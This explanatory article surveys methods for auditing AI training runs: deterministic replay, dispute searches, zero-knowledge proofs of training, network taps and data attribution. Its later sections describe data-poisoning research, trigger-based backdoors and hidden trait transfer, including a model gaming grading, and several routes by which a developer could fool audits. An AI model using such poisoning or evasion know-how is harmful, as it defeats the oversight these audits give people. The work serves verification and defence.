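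The lower figures also come from a single machine and a fairly simple way of dividing the work. Large runs often split individual layers across several chips, which must add up their partial results at every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested deterministic settings that reduced the speed of this exchange by 64% or 89% for large messages. They estimate that the better setting could add 6–10% to the time per training step, or much less if the chips can keep computing while they communicate. They propose a custom routine to remove this slowdown, but have not tested one in a full training run.

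### Searching for the first disputed step

Once honest runs give identical results, an auditor can use optimistic verification, in which the client accepts the developer's model unless someone disputes it. In Srivastava and colleagues' version, an auditor who suspects cheating repeats the whole run and hashes the weights at the same points as the developer. Both parties put their hashes in Merkle trees. If the roots match, the developer passes. Otherwise, the two parties search for the first point where their hashes differ.

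Suppose a run has a million steps and the developer secretly changed the data at step 700,001. The two parties start with the same weights and end with different ones. They compare their hashes for step 500,000, which match, so the first difference comes later. The hashes for step 750,000 differ, so it comes no later than that. The hashes for step 625,000 match, which narrows the range to 125,000 steps. Each comparison halves the range, and $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, so about 20 comparisons are enough to find that the weights match after step 700,000 and differ after step 700,001.

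A judge can settle the dispute by repeating that one step. The same procedure exposes an auditor who makes a false accusation. A developer that refuses to reveal a hash within the time allowed fails the audit.

This method catches even a single bad step, which an auditor who replays a random sample would probably miss. But the auditor has to pay for a second full training run. The client can appoint several auditors, and one honest auditor is enough to expose the cheating.

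### Recording which way numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues wanted auditors to be able to use different GPUs from the developer's. In their method, the developer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the output of each layer to 32 bits. Results from different chips usually differ so little that rounding removes the difference.

Sometimes, though, a result falls almost exactly halfway between two possible rounded values. One of the paper's examples, which rounds from 32 bits to 16, adds 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Added in that order, they round to 23.390625, but swapping the last two gives 23.375. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded such borderline results, and the auditor copies those choices.

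With this log, the researchers got identical weights on all three types of GPU when training a 23-million-parameter image classifier and fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Each GPT-2 step, on a small batch of eight 64-token passages, added about 20 megabytes to the log, so a million such steps would add about 20 terabytes. The auditor needed very little of the log, correcting only about 20 roundings per step on average.

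A dishonest developer could falsify the log to nudge the auditor towards a particular result. The developer could still only choose among models that follow the declared recipe and differ in a few roundings. Srivastava and colleagues think this would not be enough to plant a chosen back door, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

### From a disputed step to a single operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the search to larger models. A client gives the same training job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power, who may be the client, works out which provider is wrong.

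In a training run of a million steps, Verde has each provider save perhaps 100 checkpoints and send all their hashes at once. The referee finds the first hash that differs, and the providers repeat only the 10,000 steps leading up to it, saving 100 new checkpoints. They then do the same for the 100 steps that remain in dispute. This takes three rounds, compared with 20 for a search by halves, and each provider repeats only about 1% of the run. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 100 checkpoints take up a few terabytes. A search by halves would also require the providers to have a hash ready for any step. Hashing the full state of the 8-billion-parameter model took about 15 seconds on the researchers' computer, so hashing it after each of a million steps would take about 174 days.

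Repeating the disputed step would require enough memory for the whole model, so the referee narrows the dispute further, to one of the smaller operations that make up the step, such as a matrix multiplication. The providers hash the inputs and outputs of each operation, and the referee looks for the first one where their hashes differ. If one provider has used the wrong data, a Merkle path to the agreed starting point reveals it. If one has used the wrong operation, the referee can see this from the client's description of the model. The referee recomputes the operation only when the providers agree on the operation and its inputs but report different outputs. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

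The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them collude, or all rent the same compromised data centre, the client may accept a wrong result. The client also has to pay for the training at least twice.

### Fixing the order on every chip

To make honest providers agree, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library of operations that give the same bits on different hardware without a rounding log. In matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a sum of products. RepOps lets the chip work on many entries at once, in any order, but always adds the products within an entry in the same sequence.

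The slowdown depended heavily on the hardware. Training a 1-billion-parameter model took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the older and smaller T4. This version of RepOps also worked only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per run, while training large models requires many GPUs.

### A model that anyone can replay

In September 2026, Gensyn, the company behind Verde, released OPEN-1B, a language model trained with a newer version of RepOps on a cluster of 48 H100s. It has 1.61 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Training took 27.8 days, not counting interruptions. Gensyn published the data, the training code, a hash for every step, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a program for replaying the run. By my estimate, the checkpoints take up about 13 terabytes.

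To replay a cluster's work on one computer, an auditor needs exactly the same batches the cluster used. In ordinary training software, batches can change with the number of GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues define a single numbered sequence of passages, which depends only on the dataset and the seed. With $R$ GPUs, passage $m$ goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when $m$ is divided by $R$. Passage 50 would go to GPU 2 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 18 in a cluster of 32, but it would be the same passage in the same batch.

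The GPUs also have to combine their gradients in a fixed order. Within each of the six machines, the software adds the gradients from GPU 0 to GPU 7. It then combines the machines' totals, $g_1$ to $g_6$, in pairs:

$$\big((g_1 + g_2) + (g_3 + g_4)\big) + (g_5 + g_6)$$

An auditor's computer does each GPU's work in turn and adds up the results in the same pattern the GPUs used. The program runs on consumer Nvidia GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors.

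Checking a single step can still require a long calculation. To check step 12,345, an auditor has to start from the checkpoint at step 12,300 and replay 45 steps. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on a single machine, one H100 would need about 15 minutes per step in the main part of the run, or about 11 hours for all 45 steps. A consumer GPU would take longer. Replaying the whole run on one H100 would take about 2.4 years.

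Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to certify different steps until they have covered the whole run. If each certified the steps between two consecutive checkpoints, about 810 volunteers would be enough. Complete coverage would reveal even one undeclared batch, but not what the model had learned from the declared ones.

Donaghy and colleagues do not report how many steps outsiders have certified, so it is unclear how much of the run anyone but Gensyn has checked. The run stopped several times, and as part of their own evidence, they compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones after each restart from a checkpoint.

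Gensyn has a commercial interest in this technology. Srivastava and colleagues list it among the companies that train models for clients, and describe its plan for a network of many untrusted GPUs. The *OPEN-1B* report calls RepOps proprietary. Every replay depends on this library, so a mistake or hidden feature could affect the original run and the replay in the same way, and the hashes would still match. A second, independently written version of the library would make matching hashes more convincing.

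### What OPEN-1B cost in speed and quality

Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with standard PyTorch on the same model and data. To save time, they had trained OPEN-1B with 8-bit numbers for most of the matrix multiplications, while the PyTorch version used 16-bit numbers. The table shows processing speed without hashing, in thousands of tokens per second.

| Machines, with eight GPUs each | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit | PyTorch's advantage over 8-bit RepOps |
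|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 5.2 times |

When both ran at 16 bits, PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast as RepOps on one machine and 8.8 times as fast on six. The gap narrows mostly because PyTorch spends a larger share of its time than RepOps does waiting for the network, which was slow in this cluster. With a faster network, the gap might not narrow as much.

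Hashing took about 6 seconds per step, or 21% of the running time on six machines. With hashing included, OPEN-1B trained about 6.7 times more slowly than the PyTorch version. The same cluster could have processed the 400 billion tokens with PyTorch in about four days. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the hashing time by doing the hashing on the GPUs.

The model is also less accurate. By the end of training, its loss was about 0.2 nats higher than the 16-bit PyTorch version's (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), so it typically gave the correct next token about 18% less probability. The two versions differ in both software and number format, but the 8-bit numbers are the likely cause, since changing the order of additions only affects the last digits. Reproducibility is still indirectly responsible, because the researchers chose 8-bit numbers to make up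 for the slowness of RepOps.

On a set of standard tests, OPEN-1B averaged 25.4, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OLMo 2 1B had trained on ten times as much text, so the gap is weak evidence that reproducibility hurts performance.

Writing new routines can also introduce mistakes. During development, an 8-bit attention routine wrongly returned zero gradients for part of the model, and training slowly became less stable until the researchers found the fault.

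### Why agreement across chips costs so much more

On identical hardware, a developer can keep most of the chipmaker's fast routines and replace only those whose results vary. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' test, ordinary matrix multiplication contributed only about 0.8 percentage points to the slowdown. Different chips produce identical results only if they all follow the same sequence of operations, even where it suits none of them. Donaghy and colleagues say the general rule is to adopt the behaviour of the least capable chip. For example, RepOps makes every chip replace tiny numbers with zero because Apple's GPUs do.

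Using 8-bit whole numbers recovers some of the speed. Sums of whole numbers need no rounding as long as they fit in the space available, so the chip can add them in whatever order is fastest. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no leading model's initial training is currently done entirely this way.

Determinism on identical hardware is probably the only practical choice for developers of large models at present, because they can tolerate a slowdown of a few per cent, but one of five times or more would use up most of their computing budget. The auditor would then need access to the developer's type of chip, perhaps years after the run. Alternatively, the auditor's software could imitate the original chip. Xia and colleagues cite Hawkeye, a 2026 system that exactly reproduces Nvidia GPUs' matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. This might let developers keep their fast routines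 while auditors do the slow work, but a full replay would have to imitate every other operation too.

### When a chip makes a mistake

Even with perfectly deterministic software, an honest run may not pass, because chips occasionally produce wrong results without warning. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At those rates, a run of 10 million GPU-hours, roughly what a 405-billion-parameter model needs, would contain between 100 and 1,000 errors. OPEN-1B's run of 32,000 GPU-hours would contain between 0.3 and 3.

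If such an error changed the weights, a correct replay of that step would not match the record, and the auditor could not tell from the mismatch alone whether the developer had cheated. A dishonest developer could try to pass off deliberate changes as hardware faults, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the problem of telling the two apart as open. The developer could reduce the ambiguity by replaying its own steps during training and correcting any errors before sealing the record, but this would require extra computation.

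## Proving how a model was trained without revealing data or weights

Replay requires the developer to hand over checkpoints and training data, which are among its most valuable secrets. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a copyright holder who wants to know whether a company trained a model on their work. The company may also hold data that it cannot release at all, such as medical records. The two sides could appoint an outside expert, but the expert would need to understand training deeply, have strong security and be trusted by both sides.

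Another option is multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute something together without showing one another their inputs. If some parties may cheat, these methods require an enormous amount of communication. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training even an eight-layer image classifier this way could take up to 5 petabytes of traffic and cost $450,000 in network fees.

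### What a zero-knowledge proof offers

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A developer could use one to prove a statement like "I have a dataset with this Merkle root, and training on it with the declared program produces weights with this hash". The auditor would check the proof without seeing the dataset or the weights. An honest developer can always produce a proof that passes, and a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing unless someone breaks the underlying cryptography.

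Most of these systems also produce succinct proofs, which are short and quick to check. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that people in the cryptocurrency industry often call any succinct proof "zero-knowledge", although some succinct proofs hide nothing. A developer with secrets to protect needs a proof that is both succinct and zero-knowledge.

Unlike sampled replay, a proof of a whole training run would catch even a single bad step. The auditor would also not need trusted hardware or the developer's type of chip. The obstacle is how much computation the developer needs to produce the proof.

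### A training step as equations

Proof systems work with numbers in a finite field, which contains only the numbers 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$. Larger results wrap around, so if $p$ is 97, 60 + 50 is 13. Many systems use primes with about 77 digits so that calculations on a model's weights never wrap around.

A finite field has no decimal fractions, so the developer multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds it to a whole number, a method called fixed-point arithmetic. In the earlier example, the weight is 0.50, the gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01. With a scale of 1,000, these become 500, 2,000 and 10. The gradient times the learning rate is then 20,000, which the developer has to divide by 1,000 to return to a scale of 1,000. The field has no ordinary division either, so the developer supplies the answer, 20, and the remainder, 0. The proof then shows that 20,000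 = 20 × 1,000 + 0 and that the remainder is between 0 and 999. The new weight is 500 − 20 = 480, which stands for 0.48.

Rounding down after each division would spoil the training. If the gradient is only 0.06, the update is 60 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.6, which rounds down to 0, so the weight never moves. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore round to the nearest whole number. To divide $a$ by $c$, the developer supplies $b$ and $r$ such that

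$$2a + c = 2c \cdot b + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 2c$$

Here 2 × 600 + 1,000 = 2,000 × 1 + 200, so the answer is 1 and the weight changes. Rounding down instead of to the nearest number lowered the accuracy of three image classifiers by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, describe how to prove a complete fine-tuning step for a large language model. They have since renamed their system VeriLoRA. It uses LoRA, in which the weights added to an original matrix $W$ are the product of two small trainable matrices, $B$ and $A$:

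$$W' = W + BA$$

The developer first commits to the weights, the batch and the intermediate results. The proof must then cover the forward pass, in which the model predicts the text in the batch and the program computes the loss. Most of this computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of sums of products and translates directly into equations.

Other operations, such as activation functions, need lookup tables. A public table lists every permitted input with its correct output, and the developer proves that each pair it used is in the table. The proof merges each pair into one number by adding the input to $\alpha$ times the output, where $\alpha$ is a random number that the auditor picks after the developer has committed to the pairs. Suppose the table gives an output of 5 for an input of 3, but the developer used 6. If $\alpha$ is 1,000, the developer's pair becomes 6,003, while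 the correct one is 5,003. The developer could not know $\alpha$ in advance, so it could not choose a false pair to match another entry.

The backward pass calculates the gradients. It uses the same kinds of operation, with extra tables for the derivatives of the activation functions. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W'$, the gradients for the two small matrices are $GA^\top$ for $B$ and $B^\top G$ for $A$. Finally, the proof covers the update, where $\eta$ is the learning rate:

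$$B_{\text{new}} = B - \eta\, G A^\top, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = A - \eta\, B^\top G$$

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also proves that the optimizer's running averages were updated correctly. The system can show that every example in the batch belongs to the declared dataset without revealing which examples they are.

### Checking a long sum with a few random numbers

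The auditor would gain little if checking all these equations took as long as training. The sumcheck protocol, which most proof systems for large models use, lets the auditor check an enormous sum in few rounds.

Suppose the developer has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. The two sides treat the numbers as values of a function at the four corners of a square:

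$$f(x,y) = 3(1-x)(1-y) + 5(1-x)y + 2x(1-y) + 7xy$$

When $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, the formula gives the four original numbers, but it is also defined for all other values of $x$ and $y$. In the first round, the developer adds the values of $f$ at $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ and sends the result, $g(x) = f(x,0) + f(x,1) = 8 + x$. The auditor checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 17$ and picks a random $x$, say 10. The developer now has to show that $f(10,0) + f(10,1)$ equals $g(10)$, which is 18.

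In the second round, the developer sends $h(y) = f(10,y) = -7 + 32y$. The auditor checks that $h(0) + h(1) = 18$ and picks a random $y$, say 4, which gives $h(4) = 121$. The developer then uses its commitment to prove that $f(10,4) = 121$.

A developer who claimed that the sum was 18 would have to send a false line in the first round, such as $8 + 2x$. Two different lines cross at most once, so at a random $x$ the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value. The developer would then have to defend another false claim in the next round, and the final check against the commitment would expose it.

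Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The developer still has to go through all the terms, which is one reason proving is much slower than checking. In practice, software can replace the auditor's random numbers with hashes of the messages so far. Zero-knowledge versions also mask the values the developer sends, which would otherwise leak information about the data.

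### Folding the steps into one proof

To prove a whole training run, the developer has to show that each step starts where the previous one ended. In Akgül and colleagues' system, the proof of each step includes hashes of the model before and after the step. The developer combines two neighbouring proofs by producing a new proof that both are valid and that the first proof's "after" hash matches the second's "before" hash. It then combines the resulting proofs in the same way, halving their number each round, so 1,024 steps take ten rounds to reduce to a single proof. The final proof is about 4–6 megabytes.

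The same proof can also show that the training data stayed within set limits. For example, a developer could declare that at most 5% of the examples in each epoch are medical texts, and prove it without revealing any of them. The auditor still has to trust the labels that mark which examples are medical.

### What proofs of training have cost

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) needs much less computation because it proves a property of the finished model instead of the training steps. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times below are only roughly comparable.

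| System | What the developer proves | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit (2024) | One training step on one image | Image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | 48–328 s | 10 ms |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters | about 250 s | 14–31% of the proving time |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | Every step of a LoRA run | Size not reported | 16.8–31.2 s per step | under 200 ms for the final proof |
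| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The finished model's loss on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 s | under 0.5 s |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The same | 13 billion parameters | 131 s | under 0.5 s |

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZKAudit, which lets a developer prove how a model was trained and then prove the answers to an auditor's questions about the hidden data or weights. In one test, comparing 1,020 training images with a copyright holder's image cost $108. In another, estimating where a recommender system ranked a film, to within one percentage point, cost $10.59. The models were small, but the tests show what an auditor could ask. The auditor has to know the question beforehand because they can't browse the hidden data. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against poisoned data.

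VeriLoRA works on much larger models, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review that shares an author with VeriLoRA, reports that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 250 seconds per step, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take one GPU about 69 hours to prove. The proof has to account for every intermediate value, and for one step of a 7-billion-parameter model these total about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory. They fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time. GPUs are also fastest at 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, whereas many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits.

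In Xia and colleagues' own tests of VeriLoRA, proving that the step used the committed original weights took about 12 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter model, whether the input was 64 or 2,048 tokens long. LoRA never changes these weights, so a developer might be able to spread this proving time over many steps. The time needed to prove the intermediate results rose from about 7 to 68 seconds over the same range of input lengths.

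The times for Verifiable Fine-Tuning are much shorter, but they are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the underlying model. Both systems also depend on LoRA. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, for proving the training of all the weights of a neural network. Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters.

### Why fixed-point proofs describe a different computation

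A chip that keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gets 1.00, as in the earlier example. In fixed-point arithmetic with a scale of 1,000, the same sum is 1,000 + 4 + 4 = 1,008, which represents 1.008. A proof of the second result can be valid without describing what the chip did. These differences build up over a training run.

A developer could avoid the mismatch by training in fixed-point arithmetic from the start. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues did this with image classifiers and lost only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on three datasets. But rounding needs care. Suppose a model should assign probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 to two options, and the scale is 1,000. The method divides the scaled values 500 and 1,000 by their sum, 1,500. Rounding the results gives 0 and 1, when the correct scaled answers are 333 and 667, so the researchers had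 to multiply by the scale a second time before dividing. A developer training a large model this way would also have to give up the fast floating-point arithmetic its chips provide.

Alternatively, the developer can train as usual and prove that a fixed-point version of each update is close to the actual one. Akgül and colleagues accept an update if the difference is within a set tolerance, and they acknowledge that a loose tolerance weakens the guarantee. Such tolerances made early versions of replay forgeable, and they might make these proofs forgeable too.

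Proofs can also reproduce floating-point arithmetic exactly. A 2022 method cited in *ZKBoost* (2026) does this by checking every alignment and rounding bit by bit. *ZKBoost* itself, which proves the training of models built from decision trees, uses fixed-point arithmetic because it takes less computation. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) found that simulating floating-point arithmetic could make it more than 1,200 times slower to prove that a language model computed an answer correctly. Proving a training step would be harder still, because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the update.

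### Proving a result instead of the training

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by leaving the training steps out of the proof. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's loss, and a range of acceptable values. The developer then commits to the finished weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this commitment, so the developer cannot train on them. The developer runs the model on these texts and proves what the loss was. The proof takes the same amount of computation however long the training took.

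Proving that a model's weights achieve a certain test result does not show what data, code or number of training steps produced them. Suppose a developer claims to have trained a model on biomedical papers. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which such training lowered the loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, so an auditor could ask for proof that the loss is below 1.1. But the developer might have reached that loss with pirated papers, with a different dataset from the declared one, or by copying someone else's model.

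An undeclared batch that plants a back door would also pass, unless the auditor's texts contained the trigger. The method therefore tests how the model behaves rather than whether it was trained as declared. It improves on an ordinary black-box test because the developer cannot alter the answers or switch models, but it has the same limits as any test based on a sample. Estimating a failure rate to within one percentage point took about 18,400 questions. At 50 seconds each, the proofs would take one GPU about 11 days.

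An auditor could try to learn something about the training data by asking for the model's loss on a particular passage, since a very low loss may mean that the model has memorised it. Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that such tests cannot reliably confirm or rule out that a given record was in the training data.

The proving times are also less certain than they appear in the table. Liang and colleagues added up benchmarks of the separate operations, run on synthetic numbers, and estimated some of the times by interpolation. They did not time a complete proof for a real model. The developer needs another 138–206 seconds to commit to the weights of a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but can reuse this commitment in later audits.

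### A proposal to check the chips' own arithmetic

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to check the floating-point arithmetic that chips actually perform during a large model's initial training. They estimate that it would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. A 2025 report by Baker and colleagues had put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times. The new figure is an estimate for a system that nobody has built. The proposed protocol has five stages:

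1. **Commit.** The developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the model and training method.
2. **Prove a first step.** The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the developer proves one complete training step on them.
3. **Record.** At every later step, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer, and the developer publishes the hashes in a chain. Separate devices record the traffic between machines.
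4. **Challenge.** Once the auditor has signed the end of the chain, a random draw selects steps, operations and individual numbers to check.
5. **Respond.** The developer loads the saved weights, repeats the chosen calculations on its own chips, and proves that the selected numbers are correct and match the hashes.

The developer's chips supply all the intermediate values, so the proof only has to check them, not redo the training. For example, to check that a chip that keeps three significant digits correctly rounded 1.23 × 1.23 to 1.51, the proof can show that 123 × 123 = 151 × 100 + 29 and that 29 is less than half of 100. For the number formats that real chips use, the researchers estimate that checking each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations.

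A large matrix product contains far too many of these operations to check them all. With exact numbers, the auditor can instead check that $C = AB$ by picking a random vector $r$ and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. Floating-point rounding breaks this check, because the two sides would differ slightly even for an honest developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore recompute 4,605 randomly chosen entries of the product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about $10^{-20}$.

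Smaller changes are harder to catch. In the researchers' example, one matrix product has about 34 million entries, so a single altered entry has about a 1 in 7,300 chance of being sampled. The researchers say their security argument for changes to fewer than 1% of entries is not a proven theorem.

### Where the low estimate comes from

Most of the estimated 2–10% overhead comes from making the run deterministic, as measured on a single machine. Hashing would add 0.5–1.5% with optimised software that has yet to be written. The proofs would add only about 0.3%, because they would cover very little of the run.

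Proving one operation in one step would take about 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs and cost up to $12. Proving a complete step would take about seven hours and cost $14,000. For a run of 100,000 steps with a budget of $100 million, the researchers suggest 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or more layers, and ten complete steps, for a total of $326,000. Proving every step at the same price would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget. The $326,000 estimate therefore depends on sampling, which can miss a few bad steps, as it can in replay.

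Sampling works better for enforcing a limit on computing power, because a developer who breaks such a limit usually has to cheat on a large scale. If a developer trains on $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, $Q$ random checks of the training inputs catch it with probability

$$P = 1 - \alpha^{-Q}$$

If a model was trained on twice the declared data, seven checks give a 99% chance of detecting the extra data. The same chance takes 49 checks if there was 10% more data, and about 4,600 if there was 0.1% more. A small set of poisoned examples could add much less than 0.1%.

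The developer could also commit to a limit on computation before training starts. Each proof would then include a running total and show that it was still below the limit.

### Network taps

A developer could publish a consistent chain of hashes for a training run that never took place and use its chips for something else. To prevent this, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want auditors to install network taps, devices that copy and hash the data passing between machines without interfering with it. In a large training run, machines have to exchange data at every step, and if the software is deterministic, the declared inputs determine exactly what they should send. The developer's proofs would have to match the hashes from the taps.

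The taps could also reveal undeclared training steps without any cryptographic proof. If the machines exchanged gradients 100,500 times but the developer declared 100,000 steps, the auditor could find the discrepancy by comparing the two numbers.

Until such taps are available, developers could use network cards that hash the traffic and sign the results. The auditor would then have to trust the cards' firmware and manufacturer, as with other trusted hardware. Neither taps nor these cards can observe traffic between GPUs inside the same machine, so a developer could fine-tune the finished model on a single eight-GPU machine without sending any gradients past either device.

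The taps need more research. They would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and auditors would need a reliable way to match the bytes on the network to the numbers in the model. Current communication software has no stable public format for these bytes.

### What the proposal does not cover yet

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems, including both of these. They think the riskiest is proving the backward pass in floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has done for a complete language model. Their first target is a model with only a million parameters. If the proof turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. They think a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months if several research communities work on the problems in parallel.

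The protocol is also limited to dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, the developer would have to commit at every step to which experts each token is routed to, and prove that the routing was computed correctly.

Reinforcement learning is another gap, because the developer would have to prove that the model produced the answers it was trained on and that each answer received the right reward. If a second model assigns the rewards, the developer would also have to prove how it trained that model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming problems, where a fixed rule can determine whether an answer is correct.

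## Tracing a model's behaviour to concepts and training data

Replaying every step of a training run, or checking a proof of it, can confirm which documents the model trained on and in what order, but it doesn't show how those documents affected the model. To find that out, an auditor has to link a particular behaviour to the data that caused it, or to something inside the model that a person can understand.

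### What a faultless record leaves open

A tiny part of a dataset can change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's dataset.

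A developer could collect such documents from the web without noticing, declare them truthfully and pass every check of its record. Reading a sample of the data would probably not reveal them. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset has about 260 million documents, and a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including a poisoned one.

A related experiment is mildly encouraging for auditors looking for undeclared poison. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor, perhaps because learning it takes a minimum number of separate updates. An attacker may therefore be unable to hide the whole attack in two or three training steps. If the examples are spread over 250 steps, an auditor who replays a random 1% of all steps has a 92% chance of replaying at least one that contains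 poison.

The effect of a document can also depend on the rest of the dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not produce this behaviour, and training on 20 times as many lists written under the German instruction produced at most 4% German answers.

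In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can link German to either. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $L$ is the share of the trait that appears when a chat mentions the trigger, $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how much evidence it takes to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding unrelated text ($q = 0$) leaves it at 0.03.

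They found the same pattern with a harmful trait. In the poisoned examples, a model gamed the grading of small tasks under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When harmless examples replaced four fifths of the data, the rate under that prompt rose to 15.7%, but the rate under an ordinary prompt was only 4.5%.

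Data can therefore pass a safety screen and still misalign a model trained on it. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, because the language-model experiments used only fine-tuning, on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

### Searching the training data for matching text

Training data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a given output. The simplest approach is to search the training data for passages that match part of the output word for word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool that does this.

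Searching the training data for matching text is useful when an auditor suspects that a model has copied a protected text or repeated a false claim from a particular website. But a match only shows that the model could have learned the words there. If the same sentence appears in 1,000 documents, the search does not show which of them mattered, or whether the model would have written it anyway. The search also fails when the training data that caused an answer looks nothing like the answer. In the experiment with Michael, a search for the words of a German answer would never lead to the lists of numbers.

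### Influence functions

A causal method has to estimate what the model would have done if the developer had left an example out. Retraining without the example would answer this directly, but it takes a whole training run for each example or group of examples. Influence functions, which come from classical statistics, estimate the answer from the finished model. For a training set of $n$ examples, the predicted change in the loss on an output $q$ when the developer removes example $i$ is

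$$\Delta_q \approx \frac{1}{n}\; g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

The vectors $g_q$ and $g_i$ are the gradients of the loss on the output and on the training example. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves as each pair of weights changes. A positive result means that the example made the output more likely.

In the formula, the term $H^{-1}g_i/n$ predicts the change in the weights. Suppose a model has a single weight and trains on 100 numbers, with half the squared error as its loss. The best weight is the average of the numbers, say 3. If one of the numbers is 13, its gradient is 3 − 13 = −10. The Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing this number would change the weight by −10/100, from 3 to 2.9. The average of the other 99 numbers is 2.899.

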